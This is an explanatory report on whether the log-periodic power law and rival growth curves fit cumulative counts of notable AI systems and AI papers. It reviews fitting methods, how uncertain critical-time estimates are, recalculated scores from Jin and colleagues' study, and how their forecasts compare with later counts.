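Imitation is the premise that carries over best to technology. Researchers follow one another into promising topics, and companies copy successful products. Research also has a rough hierarchy, from individual researchers to groups, laboratories and countries. But imitation alone produces agreement, which doesn't necessarily produce growth. If every AI researcher switched to the same topic, the number of papers on it would jump, but the total number of AI papers might hardly change.

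In the financial model, agreement among traders affects growth only through the risk of a crash, but a cumulative count cannot crash because it never falls. The nearest equivalent is an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, which only slows the count's growth.

The compensation step does not carry over to technology at all. In the model, the price accelerates because shareholders who fear a crash demand a higher return, but nobody holds a count of AI systems as an investment. If researchers came to expect an AI winter, they would probably publish less or move to another field, so a rising risk would slow the count's growth.

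Without compensation, there is no equation d(ln p)/dt = κh to integrate, so this derivation does not produce the LPPL. The derivation could still apply to the share prices of AI companies, which have investors and can crash. A bubble in those shares might fund more AI systems, but the model has no equation for how many.

The older argument from tanks suits a count better in one way. Like a count, damage to a tank accumulates and is hard to reverse. But the engineers knew which load was rising and what failure would look like, and they could burst another tank to check their method. There is only one history of AI to fit, and it is unclear what would correspond to the load or the rupture.

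### Growth that feeds on itself

Faster-than-exponential growth does not require a market. Johansen and Sornette's study of world population also contains a model in which population, capital, research and technology all speed one another up. They found that the combination can accelerate dramatically even if none of its parts would alone.

A simplified example shows why. Let P be the number of researchers and T the quality of their tools, and suppose that

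dP/dt = rPT and dT/dt = rPT

If the tools never improved, P would grow exponentially at the rate rT, and if the number of researchers stayed fixed, T would also grow exponentially. If both can grow and start at 1, they stay equal, so each follows dP/dt = rP², the hyperbolic growth law with δ = 1. AI could plausibly have this kind of feedback, since better systems attract money and researchers and also help with the research. That would be a reason to expect an accelerating trend, which supports the power-law part of the LPPL, but the solution doesn't oscillate, so it gives no reason to add the cosine.

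Sornette and the atmospheric scientist Kayo Ide get a ripple by adding a force that pulls growth back. Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, apply the same pair of equations to share prices, damaged materials and world population. In the population version, y is the logarithm of the population divided by the number of people the Earth can sustain in the long run, and v is the population's growth rate:

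dy/dt = v

dv/dt = αv|v|^(a−1) − γy|y|^(b−1)

The α term is the feedback, which makes fast growth even faster. The γ term pulls the population back towards the sustainable level. When b is above 1, this pull is weak near that level and much stronger further away. The pull alone would make the population swing above and below the sustainable level for ever, while the feedback alone would produce a singularity if a is above 1. Together they produce swings that get larger and faster, until the feedback dominates and the population moves towards the singularity without reversing.

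This resembles the LPPL, but the swings do not in general shorten by a constant factor. In the LPPL, the length of each ripple is proportional to the time left. According to the scaling laws in Sornette and Ide, in *Theory of self-similar oscillatory finite-time singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, the length of a swing is instead proportional to the time left raised to the power

q = (b − 1)/[(b + 1)(a − 1)]

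Here the time left is measured to a date set by the swings, which need not be the date of the final singularity. With a = 2.5 and b = 3, q is one third, so when the time left has shrunk to an eighth, the swings are still half as long as before. LPPL ripples would be an eighth as long. Sornette and Ide recover a constant factor only in the limit where a approaches 2 and b becomes infinite. The number of swings is also finite, because the last stretch has none.

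A more basic problem is that the population shrinks during part of each swing, when v is negative, whereas a cumulative count cannot fall. The equations might suit the number of new systems per year, which can rise and fall, but that would be a new model, and its swings would still shorten by a constant factor only in the limiting case.

In the online essay *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey uses the LPPL as an example of a falsifiable forecast and suggests a mechanism specific to AI. A few leading laboratories watch one another closely. They sometimes race to release models and build data centres, and sometimes pause to train new models, review safety or raise money. If competition keeps intensifying, each cycle may be shorter than the last. Runchey is discussing METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, but does not fit the curve to any data.

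Laboratories plausibly alternate in this way, but it is less clear why their cycles should shorten by the same factor each time, and Runchey gives no equation that implies this. Training a large model and building a data centre also take time, which probably sets a minimum length for a cycle. The count of notable AI systems begins in 1950, and competition between today's laboratories cannot explain slow and fast periods from decades before they existed.

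### Successive waves with ceilings

A much simpler explanation for the uneven growth of AI is that it has come in waves, each of which eventually ran out of ideas. Jin and colleagues favour this account. In their description, a generation of technology grows until it hits a bottleneck, and growth resumes when a theoretical breakthrough starts the next generation. They express this as a multi-logistic model, a sum of logistic curves:

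N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/[1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)]

Each wave has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and duration wᵢ, while a₀ is a starting level. A cumulative count made of such waves never falls. It climbs steeply around each midpoint and flattens in between, much like an LPPL with a small ripple. The timing differs from an LPPL's because the midpoints depend on when breakthroughs happen, so the gaps between them can become shorter, longer or neither.

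In this model the waves are independent. Roman and Bertolotti connect them by letting progress in one technology raise the ceiling of related ones. In their first model, ten technologies each follow a logistic curve, and one that has levelled off can start to grow again when related technologies advance. They compare this with computer chips, where clock speeds stopped rising but the number of transistors kept growing as manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip.

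In this model, technologies that grew quickly but had little influence on one another all stagnated early and at a low level. Those that grew more slowly but shared more kept growing for longer and reached a higher level. Roman and Bertolotti liken the fast case to private companies that guard their discoveries, and the slow case to universities.

Their second model tracks supply, demand and investment for a single product. Demand recovers over time, supply uses it up, and successful sales attract more investment. If investment responds weakly to sales, the market settles down. If the response exceeds a critical strength, the market goes through cycles of equal length without any outside shock.

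The final version combines the two models, and the cycles can become irregular. When investment responds weakly and technologies have little influence on each other, the market still settles down after an initial overshoot. When Roman and Bertolotti made the influence five times stronger, they got chaotic booms and busts. Two simulations that started from almost the same demand soon behaved quite differently. Booms and busts generally grew larger until demand collapsed to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the connections became unstable more easily.

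Roman and Bertolotti see a resemblance to the 1980s, when heavy investment in expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) ended in an AI winter. They do not claim that another winter is inevitable. They chose their parameters to illustrate typical behaviour rather than calibrating them to real markets, so the model shows how over-investment could cause a winter but cannot be used to predict when. Its cycles are either regular or chaotic, and they do not converge towards a critical time.

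### Which account predicts a constant factor?

Of these mechanisms, only imitation in a strictly repeating hierarchy leads directly to ripples that shorten by a constant factor, though Ide and Sornette's equations also do so in a limiting case. The hierarchy produces these ripples only at a critical point. Nobody has identified what would become critical in a technology, or shown that its communities repeat the same structure at each level. Ide and Sornette write that a general understanding of what causes discrete scale invariance is still lacking. The waves account is better supported, because the history of AI includes recognisable breakthroughs and bottlenecks, but that account gives no reason to expect a constant factor.

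In principle, the timing of the ripples could decide between the two accounts, but it takes at least four peaks to do so. If the peaks of an LPPL fall at t₁, t₂ and t₃, then

λ = (t₂ − t₁)/(t₃ − t₂) and tc = t₃ + (t₃ − t₂)/(λ − 1)

Any three peak dates give a value of λ and a critical time, as long as the second gap is shorter than the first. Peaks in 1960, 1990 and 2010 give λ = 1.5 and a critical time of 2050, even if the dates are a coincidence. Only a fourth peak can test the pattern, and in this example it would have to come between 2023 and 2024. The AI data that Jin and colleagues use would cover about three peaks if ω = 8 and tc = 2040, as in the earlier example.

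In the usual history of AI, the gaps between waves get longer, not shorter. Jin and colleagues describe three waves with two troughs between them. The first followed the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the second included the expert systems of the 1980s, and the third is the current wave of deep learning, which was still gaining strength in the early 2020s. The first two peaks are roughly 20 years apart, and the second and third about 40. These are waves of interest and funding as much as of new systems, so the ripples in an LPPL fitted to the counts could fall elsewhere. But those ripples would then need an explanation other than AI's booms and winters, which are what make the idea of ripples plausible.

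## How is the curve fitted, and how precisely can its critical time be known?

A method that Filimonov and Sornette proposed in 2011 made the LPPL fairly easy to fit. The critical time is still very uncertain, because curves with quite different critical times can match the same data almost equally well.

### From seven parameters to three

Researchers usually fit the curve by finding the values of its seven parameters that give the smallest sum of squared residuals (SSR). Once tc, m, ω and φ have values, the LPPL is a constant plus multiples of known functions of time, so ordinary linear regression gives the best A, B and C exactly. Early researchers therefore searched over only the other four.

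That search often got stuck, largely because ω and φ can compensate for each other. For yearly data from 1950 to 2023 and tc = 2040, ln(tc − t) falls from 4.50 to 2.83, so raising ω by 1 adds between 2.83 and 4.50 to the angle inside the cosine. Lowering φ by 3.67 cancels most of that change and leaves the wave at most about an eighth of a cycle out of place. Good fits therefore lie along a diagonal valley of ω and φ values, and the valley repeats because adding 2π to φ leaves the curve unchanged.

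The curve's error surface has many local minima, which are low points surrounded by worse fits. A method that only moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches. Researchers tried taboo search, which avoids places it has already visited, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best trial values, but neither guarantees the best fit.

Filimonov and Sornette took φ out of the search by expanding the cosine. With x = tc − t, the formula becomes

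N(t) = A + Bx^m + C₁x^m cos(ω ln x) + C₂x^m sin(ω ln x)

where C₁ = BC cos φ and C₂ = −BC sin φ. This is the same curve, but it now has four parameters that regression can solve and only three that need a search. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose trial values of tc, m and ω, with tc later than the last data point.
2. For each date in the data, calculate f = x^m, g = x^m cos(ω ln x) and h = x^m sin(ω ln x).
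3. Regress the data on f, g and h. This means solving four linear equations, which require the residuals to add up to zero, both as they stand and after multiplication by f, g or h. The solution is A, B, C₁ and C₂.
4. Record the SSR, change the trial values and repeat until the SSR stops falling.

The size of the ripple is then |C| = √(C₁² + C₂²)/|B|. An ordinary computer can run even a crude grid search in seconds, since 50 values for tc, 20 for m and 50 for ω require only 50,000 small regressions.

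Filimonov and Sornette tested the method on six-month stretches of the Shanghai share index between 1999 and 2011. For any given tc, they never found more than three local minima within the usual ranges of m and ω. Most of the stretches that qualified as bubbles had only one minimum, and the curve generally fitted poorly when there were two or three.

They also suggest treating tc separately. For each possible tc, the computer finds the best values of the other six parameters and records the SSR. A plot of the SSR against tc then shows whether the fit is best at one date, at several dates or at none in particular.

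The regression can use N or ln N. If the raw values span several orders of magnitude, as a cumulative count may, Sornette and colleagues advise scaling the residuals so that every data point contributes about equally.

### Which fits to accept

The algorithm returns a curve for any data, even data without ripples or a singularity, so researchers discard fits with implausible parameters. They usually require m to be between 0.1 and 0.9 and ω to be between 6 and 13, the ranges given earlier.

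These limits are partly a matter of judgement. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, cite a survey of past bubbles in which ω was roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 6.35 and a standard deviation of 1.55. On those figures, about two fifths of the bubbles would have had an ω below 6, outside the usual range. Researchers often raise the lower limit because slow ripples can come from a badly fitted trend.

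In *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator*, Shu and Zhu (2019) search for fits with ω from 1 to 50 and tc up to a third of the data's length beyond the last point. They then keep only fits with ω between 2 and 25 and tc within a fifth of the data's length. The curve must also stay within 15% of every actual price and contain a minimum number of ripples. For a series from 1950 to 2023, the search would extend to 2047, but the filter would reject any tc after mid-2037.

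Filimonov and colleagues express the limit on ripple size described earlier as a damping value, D = m/(ω|C|), which in theory should be at least 1. In practice they accept 0.8 because real crashes take weeks or months, while the theory assumes a single jump. This exception isn't justified for a cumulative count, which never falls.

If the best tc lies outside the range searched, the fitting program may return the edge of the range instead. For example, if a forecaster searches only up to 2050 and gets 2050, the best tc may be later. Filimonov and colleagues found this problem in their longer stretches of Shanghai data and called the resulting estimates completely misleading.

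### Refitting over many windows

The fitted parameters can also depend heavily on where the data start. Nobody knows exactly when a bubble began, so researchers now usually fit the same series many times, using stretches of data, called windows, with different starting dates.

Shu and Zhu fit the curve to 141 windows that all end on the same day, with lengths from 750 trading days down to 50 in steps of five. The LPPL confidence indicator is the fraction of these fits that pass the filters. A high value means that the pattern does not depend much on the choice of starting date.

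For the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares, the indicator reached 0.27 in 2007, the year of a major crash, which means about 38 of the 141 windows passed. On 11 June 2015, the day before another peak, it was 0.118. Most windows failed both times, and these values are high only compared with those from calmer periods. The indicator is not a probability, so a value of 0.27 does not mean a 27% chance of a crash.

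The windows also overlap. A 750-day window and a 745-day window contain nearly the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence. The problem would be worse for yearly counts. Data from 1950 to 2023 give 55 windows of at least 20 years that end in 2023, but the shortest would contain only about one ripple if ω = 8 and tc = 2040.

Refitting seems to date a bubble's start better than its end, but the end is the date that matters for a technology forecast. Shu and Zhu cite tests by Demos, Zhang and Sornette, in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*, which found that the data constrain the start much more tightly.

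### Why tc is a sloppy parameter

Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, trace the instability to the formula itself. Close to the best fit, the SSR, as a function of the formula's seven parameters, is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A parameter that lies along a flat direction is called sloppy, because it can change a great deal with little effect on the fit.

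They measured the steepness of the bowl with eigenvalues, which give its curvature along seven perpendicular directions. Their main example was Hong Kong's Hang Seng index over the 834 days before its 1987 crash. The largest eigenvalue was about 2 billion times the smallest when they fitted the logarithm of the index, and about 170 billion times the smallest when they fitted the index itself. The error rises with the square of the distance from the best fit, so the ratio of about 2 billion means that one can move about 47,000 times further in the flattest direction than in the steepest for the same loss of fit.

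In the fit to logarithms, the flattest direction was almost entirely tc, with a small contribution from φ. In the fit to the index itself, A and B were the least constrained parameters, followed by tc. The exact ratios depend on the units, such as whether tc is in days or years, so they are only a rough guide. But Brée and colleagues found eigenvalues separated by orders of magnitude in every crash they fitted.

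One way the fitted tc can shift is through a change in ω that offsets its effect on the latest ripples. Around date t, a ripple lasts roughly 2π(tc − t)/ω, so its length stays the same if ω and the time left until tc both increase by half. For data ending in 2023, a curve with tc = 2040 and ω = 8 and one with tc = mid-2048 and ω = 12 both have ripples of about 13 years at the end of the series. Both values of ω are within the usual range. The two curves differ mainly in the early decades (around 1950, their ripples last about 71 and 52 years), when counts are small and have little effect on an ordinary least-squares fit.

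Small changes in the data can therefore shift tc substantially. According to Brée and colleagues, adding or deleting a single data point sometimes changes whether the model detects a bubble. They also object to treating the spread of tc across windows as a probability distribution. A sloppy parameter always varies from window to window, but the amount of variation may not equal the real uncertainty.

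### How far off the date can be

To measure the real uncertainty, Brée and colleagues used artificial data with a known tc. They generated 1,000 series by adding random fluctuations of realistic size to an LPPL with the parameters of the 1987 Hang Seng fit. In each series, 94% of one day's deviation from the curve carried over to the next. They then fitted the formula to longer and longer portions of the series.

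The average estimate across all 1,000 series settled on the true date about 60 trading days ahead. But a forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of tc was about half the time left. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate therefore runs from the last data point to a date twice as far away as the estimate. Brée and colleagues conclude that, at 95% confidence, the crash could come on any day.

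Suppose that a count of some technology has the same relative uncertainty, and that a fit to data ending in 2023 gives tc = 2040. The standard deviation is then half the 17 years remaining, or 8.5 years. The range within one standard deviation is 2031 to 2049, and the 95% range is 2023 to 2057. The method only considers dates after the last data point, so the lower end of the 95% range adds no information, and the fit shows only that tc is probably no later than 2057.

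This is also a favourable case. The artificial data followed an LPPL, and Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it better than it fits other crashes. Real data may follow some other curve, and then there may be no true tc.

### Would yearly counts do better or worse?

A yearly series of 16 to 60 points is much shorter than a series of 834 trading days, but the difference in information is smaller. When each day's deviation retains 94% of the previous day's, neighbouring days contain almost the same information. By the standard formula for estimating an average from such data, 834 days are equivalent to only 834 × 0.06/1.94, or about 26, independent observations.

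Cumulative counts probably also fluctuate less around their trend than share prices do. If new systems appeared independently of one another, a total of 900 would typically differ from the trend by about 30, or 3%. Less noise makes the estimate of tc more precise, provided that the growth follows the formula.

An error in a running total carries over into every later total. If ten more systems than expected appear in 2015, every later total is ten higher. Sixty yearly totals therefore contain less information than sixty independent observations. Fitting seven parameters to only 16 points leaves nine degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Yearly data also can't capture oscillations shorter than about two years, which are the ones closest to the critical time tc.

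Another disadvantage of yearly counts is that the fit may end too early to date the singularity reliably. In the artificial series, the average estimate became reliable when about 7% of the whole period was left. For a curve that runs from 1950 to 2040, that would be in 2033, and a fit that ends in 2023 still has 19% of the period to go. The low noise in yearly counts may make them better than daily prices for estimating the trend, but there is little reason to expect them to date a distant singularity more precisely.

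### The defenders' reply

Sornette and colleagues concede that "sloppiness is real" but consider it manageable. They recommend searching thoroughly for the best fit, repeating the fit from many starting dates, and using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by shuffling blocks of residuals and refitting the curve to the resulting artificial series.

They also object that the 834-day windows are too long for the standard formula. When they fitted it to the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1987, the ripples matched the index until about 1985 but were completely out of step for the last two years. A fit that started in July 1985 matched the final years but not the earlier ones. An extended version of the formula fitted the whole period well. The long windows may explain some of the instability found with share prices, but the same objection counts against fitting one LPPL to seven decades of a technology.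 An extended formula would need extra parameters, which a short yearly series can hardly support.

In their own test, Sornette and colleagues generated 200 artificial series of 240 days, with random noise and a true tc on day 300. The ten best fits to each series gave an average estimate of day 296, with a standard deviation of 20 days. That is a third of the 60 days between the end of the data and tc, compared with the half that Brée and colleagues found. If the fraction were also a third in the earlier example, the 95% range would shrink from 2023–2057 to about 2029–2051, which still spans more than twenty years.

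The defenders also use the ripples to help estimate the critical time, tc, and *Financial bubbles* (2014) identifies three precursors of that time in the formula. Brée and colleagues tested how much the ripples help on real data by setting C to zero, which removes them, and the estimate of tc became only slightly less precise. In noisy data, ω can adjust to fit different values of tc.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) raises a further difficulty with a model of runaway AI progress in which ideas arrive at random and each multiplies the rate of progress. When every idea multiplies it by the same factor, the average rate of new ideas has a log-periodic ripple. The ripple's size is 11% if each idea speeds up progress tenfold, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ if each idea doubles it. The ripple appears in an average over many possible histories, each lined up on its true singularity date. A forecaster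 sees only one history and does not know that date, and the result does not show that the ripple would be visible in a single history.

### Intervals instead of single dates

The most useful response from the defenders is to report a range of dates. Filimonov and colleagues do this with a profile likelihood. They start from the plot of the SSR against tc and convert it to a relative likelihood:

R(tc) = [SSR(tc)/SSR_min]^(−n/2)

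Here n is the number of data points and SSR_min is the lowest SSR across all dates. The best date scores 1, and the interval includes every date that scores above 0.05. A modified version also allows for uncertainty in the other parameters, which the simple version treats as known.

Their main example uses the Shanghai index for the 180 days up to its peak on 12 June 2015. The best fit put tc in early July, but a second fit, with an SSR only about 1% higher, put it on 18 June. The second date scored 0.64 under the simple likelihood and ranked slightly above the first under the modified version. Reporting only the best fit would have left out an equally plausible date nearly three weeks earlier.

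Under the formula, a shorter series allows a date's SSR to be further above the minimum before the date drops out of the interval. The limit is 0.7% with 834 independent points, about 10% with 60, and 45% with 16. Since a sloppy tc can shift a long way before the SSR rises much, an interval from a short yearly series is likely to be wide.

Likelihood intervals represent uncertainty better than single dates, but they assume that the LPPL is the right formula. In clean artificial data, Filimonov and colleagues could not identify tc 161 or 192 days ahead, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. Closer to the date, estimates from windows of different lengths gradually converged on it. In real share indices, different windows tended to give different dates. The researchers attribute this to the LPPL being only an approximation of how prices move, a source of error that no interval calculated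 from within the model can include.

Petrillo (2021), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, tested the three-parameter search on data that did not come from an LPPL. The search was used to forecast the last sudden collapse in each of 565 simulations of a chaotic system. The errors were not significantly smaller when the data ended closer to the collapse. Petrillo takes this as a good sign, because the model seems to capture something present throughout the run-up. The result is mixed for forecasters, who want a more precise date as the event approaches. Petrillo does not report how large the errors were, so the test gives little evidence of whether the dates were useful.

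### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use the 2011 method. Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, fitted the Tehran share index with a grid search over tc, m and ω and a regression for the remaining parameters. Even with data up to the crash of 9 August 2020, fits over four time windows gave critical times from 3 to 22 September. Hosseinzadeh estimates the uncertainty at several weeks.

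In three of those four windows, the best m was exactly 0.1, the bottom of the usual range. This suggests that a lower value would have fitted better, so the limit rather than the data may have determined m. Hosseinzadeh preferred the fourth window, where m was 0.46, using a score that rewards longer windows to offset the tendency of short ones to overfit. The chosen window was still the shortest of the four.

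*Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles* (2026) fits many windows for every date in its Bitcoin and Ether series. A single fit now takes little computing power, but repeating it for every date and window still takes a great deal. For a series of a few dozen yearly counts, the computing power needed would be negligible, so there is little excuse for publishing a technology forecast based on one window.

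Some researchers no longer try to estimate a date. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) instead combines the residuals of an LPPL fit with signals of investor behaviour to score how bubble-like a market looks. This may be a more realistic goal than a date, but it does not make tc any more precise. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes the approach as relevant to AI shares, because hype affects investment and hiring, but warns that it could overfit past data.

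## What happened when the curve was fitted to counts of AI systems and papers?

In February 2025, Jin and colleagues fitted the LPPL to cumulative counts of notable AI systems. It was one of four curves they compared with the multi-logistic model they were proposing. The LPPL and the multi-logistic model scored almost the same on the total count, but all of the study's forecasts come from logistic curves. The study gives no critical time, exponent or log-frequency for the LPPL, so readers can't tell what it implied for the future.

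### The data and the five curves

Jin and colleagues took the counts from Our World in Data's version of Epoch AI's list of AI systems. They used four yearly running totals, one for all systems and one each for systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. According to Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), a system counts as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry.

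The series span 74 years, from 1950 to 2023, but have only 60 data points, probably because Our World in Data lists only years in which at least one notable system appeared. A version from September 2026 lists 59 years up to 2023 and skips, for example, 1970 to 1972 and 1977 to 1979. A running total is flat in the skipped years, so leaving them out removes some of the evidence of pauses in growth. That evidence should help to distinguish a wavy curve from a smooth one.

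Jin and colleagues fitted each curve by least squares to the raw counts. They gave the multi-logistic model three waves for the total and for academia, but only two for industry and collaborations, because the first wave of AI took place almost entirely in universities. Besides R², AIC and the mean absolute percentage error, they reported the reduced chi-square, which is the SSR divided by n − k. Lower is better, and like AIC it penalises extra parameters. The scores for the total series were:

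| Curve | Reduced chi-square | AIC | Percentage error | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-logistic | 14.46 | 168.55 | 3.4% | 0.9996 |
| LPPL | 15.45 | 168.88 | 15.4% | 0.9995 |
| Logistic | 462.21 | 371.08 | 49.8% | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 1,600.71 | 443.68 | 34.7% | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 2,322.37 | 467.94 | 121.9% | 0.9231 |

The total reached about 770 systems in 2023. The typical error (the square root of SSR/n) was 3.5 systems for the multi-logistic model, 3.7 for the LPPL and 21 for the plain logistic. An R² close to 1 is easy to get on a running total, but the multi-logistic and LPPL curves fit this one much more closely than the other three did.

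The two leading models differ clearly only in percentage error. Their squared errors are almost equal, so the LPPL's higher percentage error must come mainly from the early decades, when the totals were tiny. In 1960 the count was about 12, so a miss of two systems was a 17% error. This is a weakness in describing the history of AI, but it has little bearing on forecasts of the count.

On the other series, the LPPL again usually came second. For industry, the multi-logistic model and the LPPL both had an R² of 0.9987, with AICs of 115.63 and 120.41 respectively. For collaborations, both had an R² of 0.9993, with AICs of 8.72 and 14.90, but the LPPL's percentage error was 33%, worse than the plain logistic's 17%. Only academia had a wide gap in AIC, 86.80 against 156.55.

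### Did the multi-logistic model win?

Jin and colleagues conclude that their multi-logistic model performs best on every series and suggest that multi-logistic growth "could be an objective law" of AI development. For the total count, the comparison with the LPPL is too close to support this. An AIC gap of Δ makes the worse model exp(−Δ/2) times as likely as the better one. Here Δ is 0.33, so the LPPL is about 85% as likely as the multi-logistic model.

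The small-sample correction could reverse the order of the two models. It adds 3.6 to the AIC of the multi-logistic model, which has nine fitted parameters, and 2.2 to that of the LPPL, which has seven. The LPPL's AIC is then 1.1 lower, which is also too small a difference to show which model is better.

A more thorough search might also have given the LPPL the best AIC on the total series, which required an SSR only 0.6% lower. Jin and colleagues fitted their curves with LMFIT, a Python package, and describe only one search method, the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. It accepts only steps that reduce the SSR, so it may have stopped at one of the LPPL's local minima. They don't mention repeating the search from different initial parameter values or testing other starting years.

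The AIC gaps for industry and collaborations are larger, at 4.8 and 6.2, so the LPPL is about 9% and 5% as likely as the two-wave model. Two points of each gap are the penalty for the LPPL's extra parameter, as it has seven and the two-wave model has six. But Jin and colleagues chose the number of waves for each series from its history, and AIC does not penalize that choice.

For academia, however, the gap of 70 is far too large for such adjustments to matter. The LPPL may have fitted poorly there because its ripples have to get shorter, while the gaps between the academic waves grew from about 28 to 31 years. The multi-logistic fit puts the midpoints of the three waves in 1958, 1986 and 2018.

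The midpoints for the total series are 1957, 1993 and 2024, so the gap between them shortens from 36 years to 31. If these dates were the peaks of an LPPL, they would give a scaling ratio of only 1.15, a critical time around 2228 and a log-frequency of about 44, above the usual upper limit of 13. So if the LPPL that Jin and colleagues fitted had ordinary parameters, its oscillations followed something other than the three waves in their model.

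### Recalculating the scores

The reduced chi-square and AIC both depend on the SSR, which makes it possible to check one against the other. Multiplying the reduced chi-square by (n − k)/n gives SSR/n, which then goes into the AIC formula. For the multi-logistic fit to the total series, with n = 60 and k = 9, SSR/n is 14.46 × 51/60 = 12.29. The AIC is then 60 ln 12.29 + 18 = 168.5, as published. The same calculation for the other series gives:

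| Series | Multi-logistic, published | Multi-logistic, recalculated | LPPL, published | LPPL, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 168.55 | 168.5 | 168.88 | 170.8 |
| Academia | 86.80 | 86.7 | 156.55 | 125.2 |
| Industry | 115.63 | 115.6 | 120.41 | 118.0 |
| Collaborations | 8.72 | 8.6 | 14.90 | 143.3 |

The multi-logistic results agree to within rounding. None of the LPPL results do, and two are far off.

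For collaborations, the error is almost certainly in the reduced chi-square. The study reports 9.77 for the LPPL and 2.68 for the plain logistic, which would mean that the LPPL had a much larger squared error. But it also reports a higher R² for the LPPL, and these results cannot both be true of the same data. An AIC of 14.90 is consistent with the published R².

The academia scores are harder to reconcile. The study reports an R² of 0.9979, but its reduced chi-square implies 0.9987 and its AIC implies 0.9978, so the AIC is probably more accurate. Even if the reduced chi-square were right, the multi-logistic model would still lead by 38, so it ranks first on this series either way.

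The discrepancies for the total and for industry are only about 2, but the gap between the two models on the total series is even smaller. With the recalculated AIC, the multi-logistic model leads on that series by 2.3, or by 0.8 after the small-sample correction. Which model ranks first therefore depends on which published numbers one trusts.

The same check reveals a problem with the exponential curve, whose scores agree on all four series only if it had one free parameter. An exponential normally has two, a starting value and a growth rate, so Jin and colleagues seem to have fixed one of them. They then cite the curve's poor result as strong evidence against the view that AI will keep growing exponentially.

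An exponential with both parameters free fits much better than the one in the table. Fitted to yearly points along the study's own multi-logistic curve, it has an R² of about 0.985, roughly the same as the plain logistic. The LPPL and the multi-logistic model still fit clearly better, so the count did not follow a single exponential throughout. But the large gap between the exponential and the logistic in the table is mostly due to the exponential's missing parameter.

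### What the logistic curves forecast

Jin and colleagues estimate that the current wave grows fastest in about 2024. They expect it to fade by 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and the total number of notable systems to roughly double from its 2023 level by 2040.

The date of the fade depends on how the study defines the end of a wave. It places the end two standard deviations after the midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. Two standard deviations equal 3.63 times the width parameter w. For the total series, w is 4.33 years and the midpoint is mid-2024, which puts the end in 2040. The curve implies about 95 new systems a year from 2024 to 2026, 70 in 2030, 31 in 2035 and 11 in 2040.

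The forecast ceiling is uncertain because it depends on whether the curve is fitted to the total number of systems or separately to its three components. The study does both, and the results nearly match for 2023, when the component curves add up to 768 systems and the total curve gives 771. By 2040, however, the components add up to about 1,250, which is about 450 fewer than the 1,700 given by the total curve. The total curve also puts the fastest growth later, with the midpoint of its third wave in 2024, whereas the latest midpoints of the three components run from 2017 to 2022.

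The study's 95% confidence intervals do not reflect this uncertainty. Their formula resembles the one for a straight line and leaves out the uncertainty in the ceilings, midpoints and widths. As written, it gives a range of only one or two systems either side of the 2040 forecast.

The condition about breakthroughs also makes the forecast hard to refute. If the count were still growing quickly in 2040, a defender could say that a fourth wave had begun. Jin and colleagues expect a new wave to start quietly while the old one is nearly exhausted, as in the past, so the two would be hard to tell apart at first.

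### Later counts of AI systems

The same source has two years of newer data. Stanford HAI's February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's list, taken for the AI Index, contained 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The curve for the total series implies 95 and 96, which appears to be an excellent match.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve adds about 91 systems in 2023, and a forecaster who repeated that number for the next two years would have been off by only 7% and 4%. The same snapshot lists 119 models for 2023, so either Epoch AI added many of these after the study or the curve was well below the data for that year. In the snapshot, the yearly count falls from 119 to 95 in two years, so growth has already slowed, whereas on the curve new systems are still arriving at their fastest rate.

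The components turned out very differently from their forecasts:

| Series | New systems in 2025, from the fitted curve | New systems in 2025, from the AI Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 96 | 95 |
| Industry | 48 | 87 |
| Academia | 10 | 1 |
| Collaborations | 19 | 5 |

The AI Index also counts two systems from other organisations. The study noted that industry was leading the current wave, but its curve for industry had passed its midpoint in 2022 and was slowing down. Industry then produced almost twice as many systems as the curve predicted, while academia nearly disappeared from the list. The component curves add up to 76 systems for 2025, so the result for the total was good only because the total was fitted separately.

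Changes in the definition of a notable system complicate the comparison. The criteria on Our World in Data required a system to have a learning component, show experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to pass one further test, such as having more than 1,000 citations. For systems from 2020 onwards, the compilers relied on subjective selection instead. Epoch AI now accepts a model that meets any one of several criteria, such as costing over a million dollars to develop. The newer rule favours companies and may explain part of industry's lead.

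Counts for recent years also tend to be too low at first, because new models have had little time to collect citations and Epoch AI adds the less prominent ones late. This can make growth seem to slow at the end of any series, including one that stops in 2023, and make the fitted midpoint too early. The forecast for 2026 can't be judged yet for the same reason. Our World in Data still marked that year as incomplete on 26 November 2026.

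### Later counts of AI papers

The study's second dataset is a cumulative count of AI papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It has 16 yearly points, from 2008 to 2023, with one series for the total and eight for subjects such as robotics and computer vision. Jin and colleagues fitted only the plain logistic curve to these series. They reasoned that nearly all the papers belonged to the current wave, so one logistic would be enough.

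They call this cross-validation, a term that usually means testing a model on data held back from the fit. Here, they fitted a curve to a second dataset and compared the dates. The curve for all AI papers put the midpoint in late 2024, close to that for AI systems, and the end of the wave in 2036. The agreement is some evidence that both counts grew similarly up to 2023, but it does not test whether either curve could predict later years.

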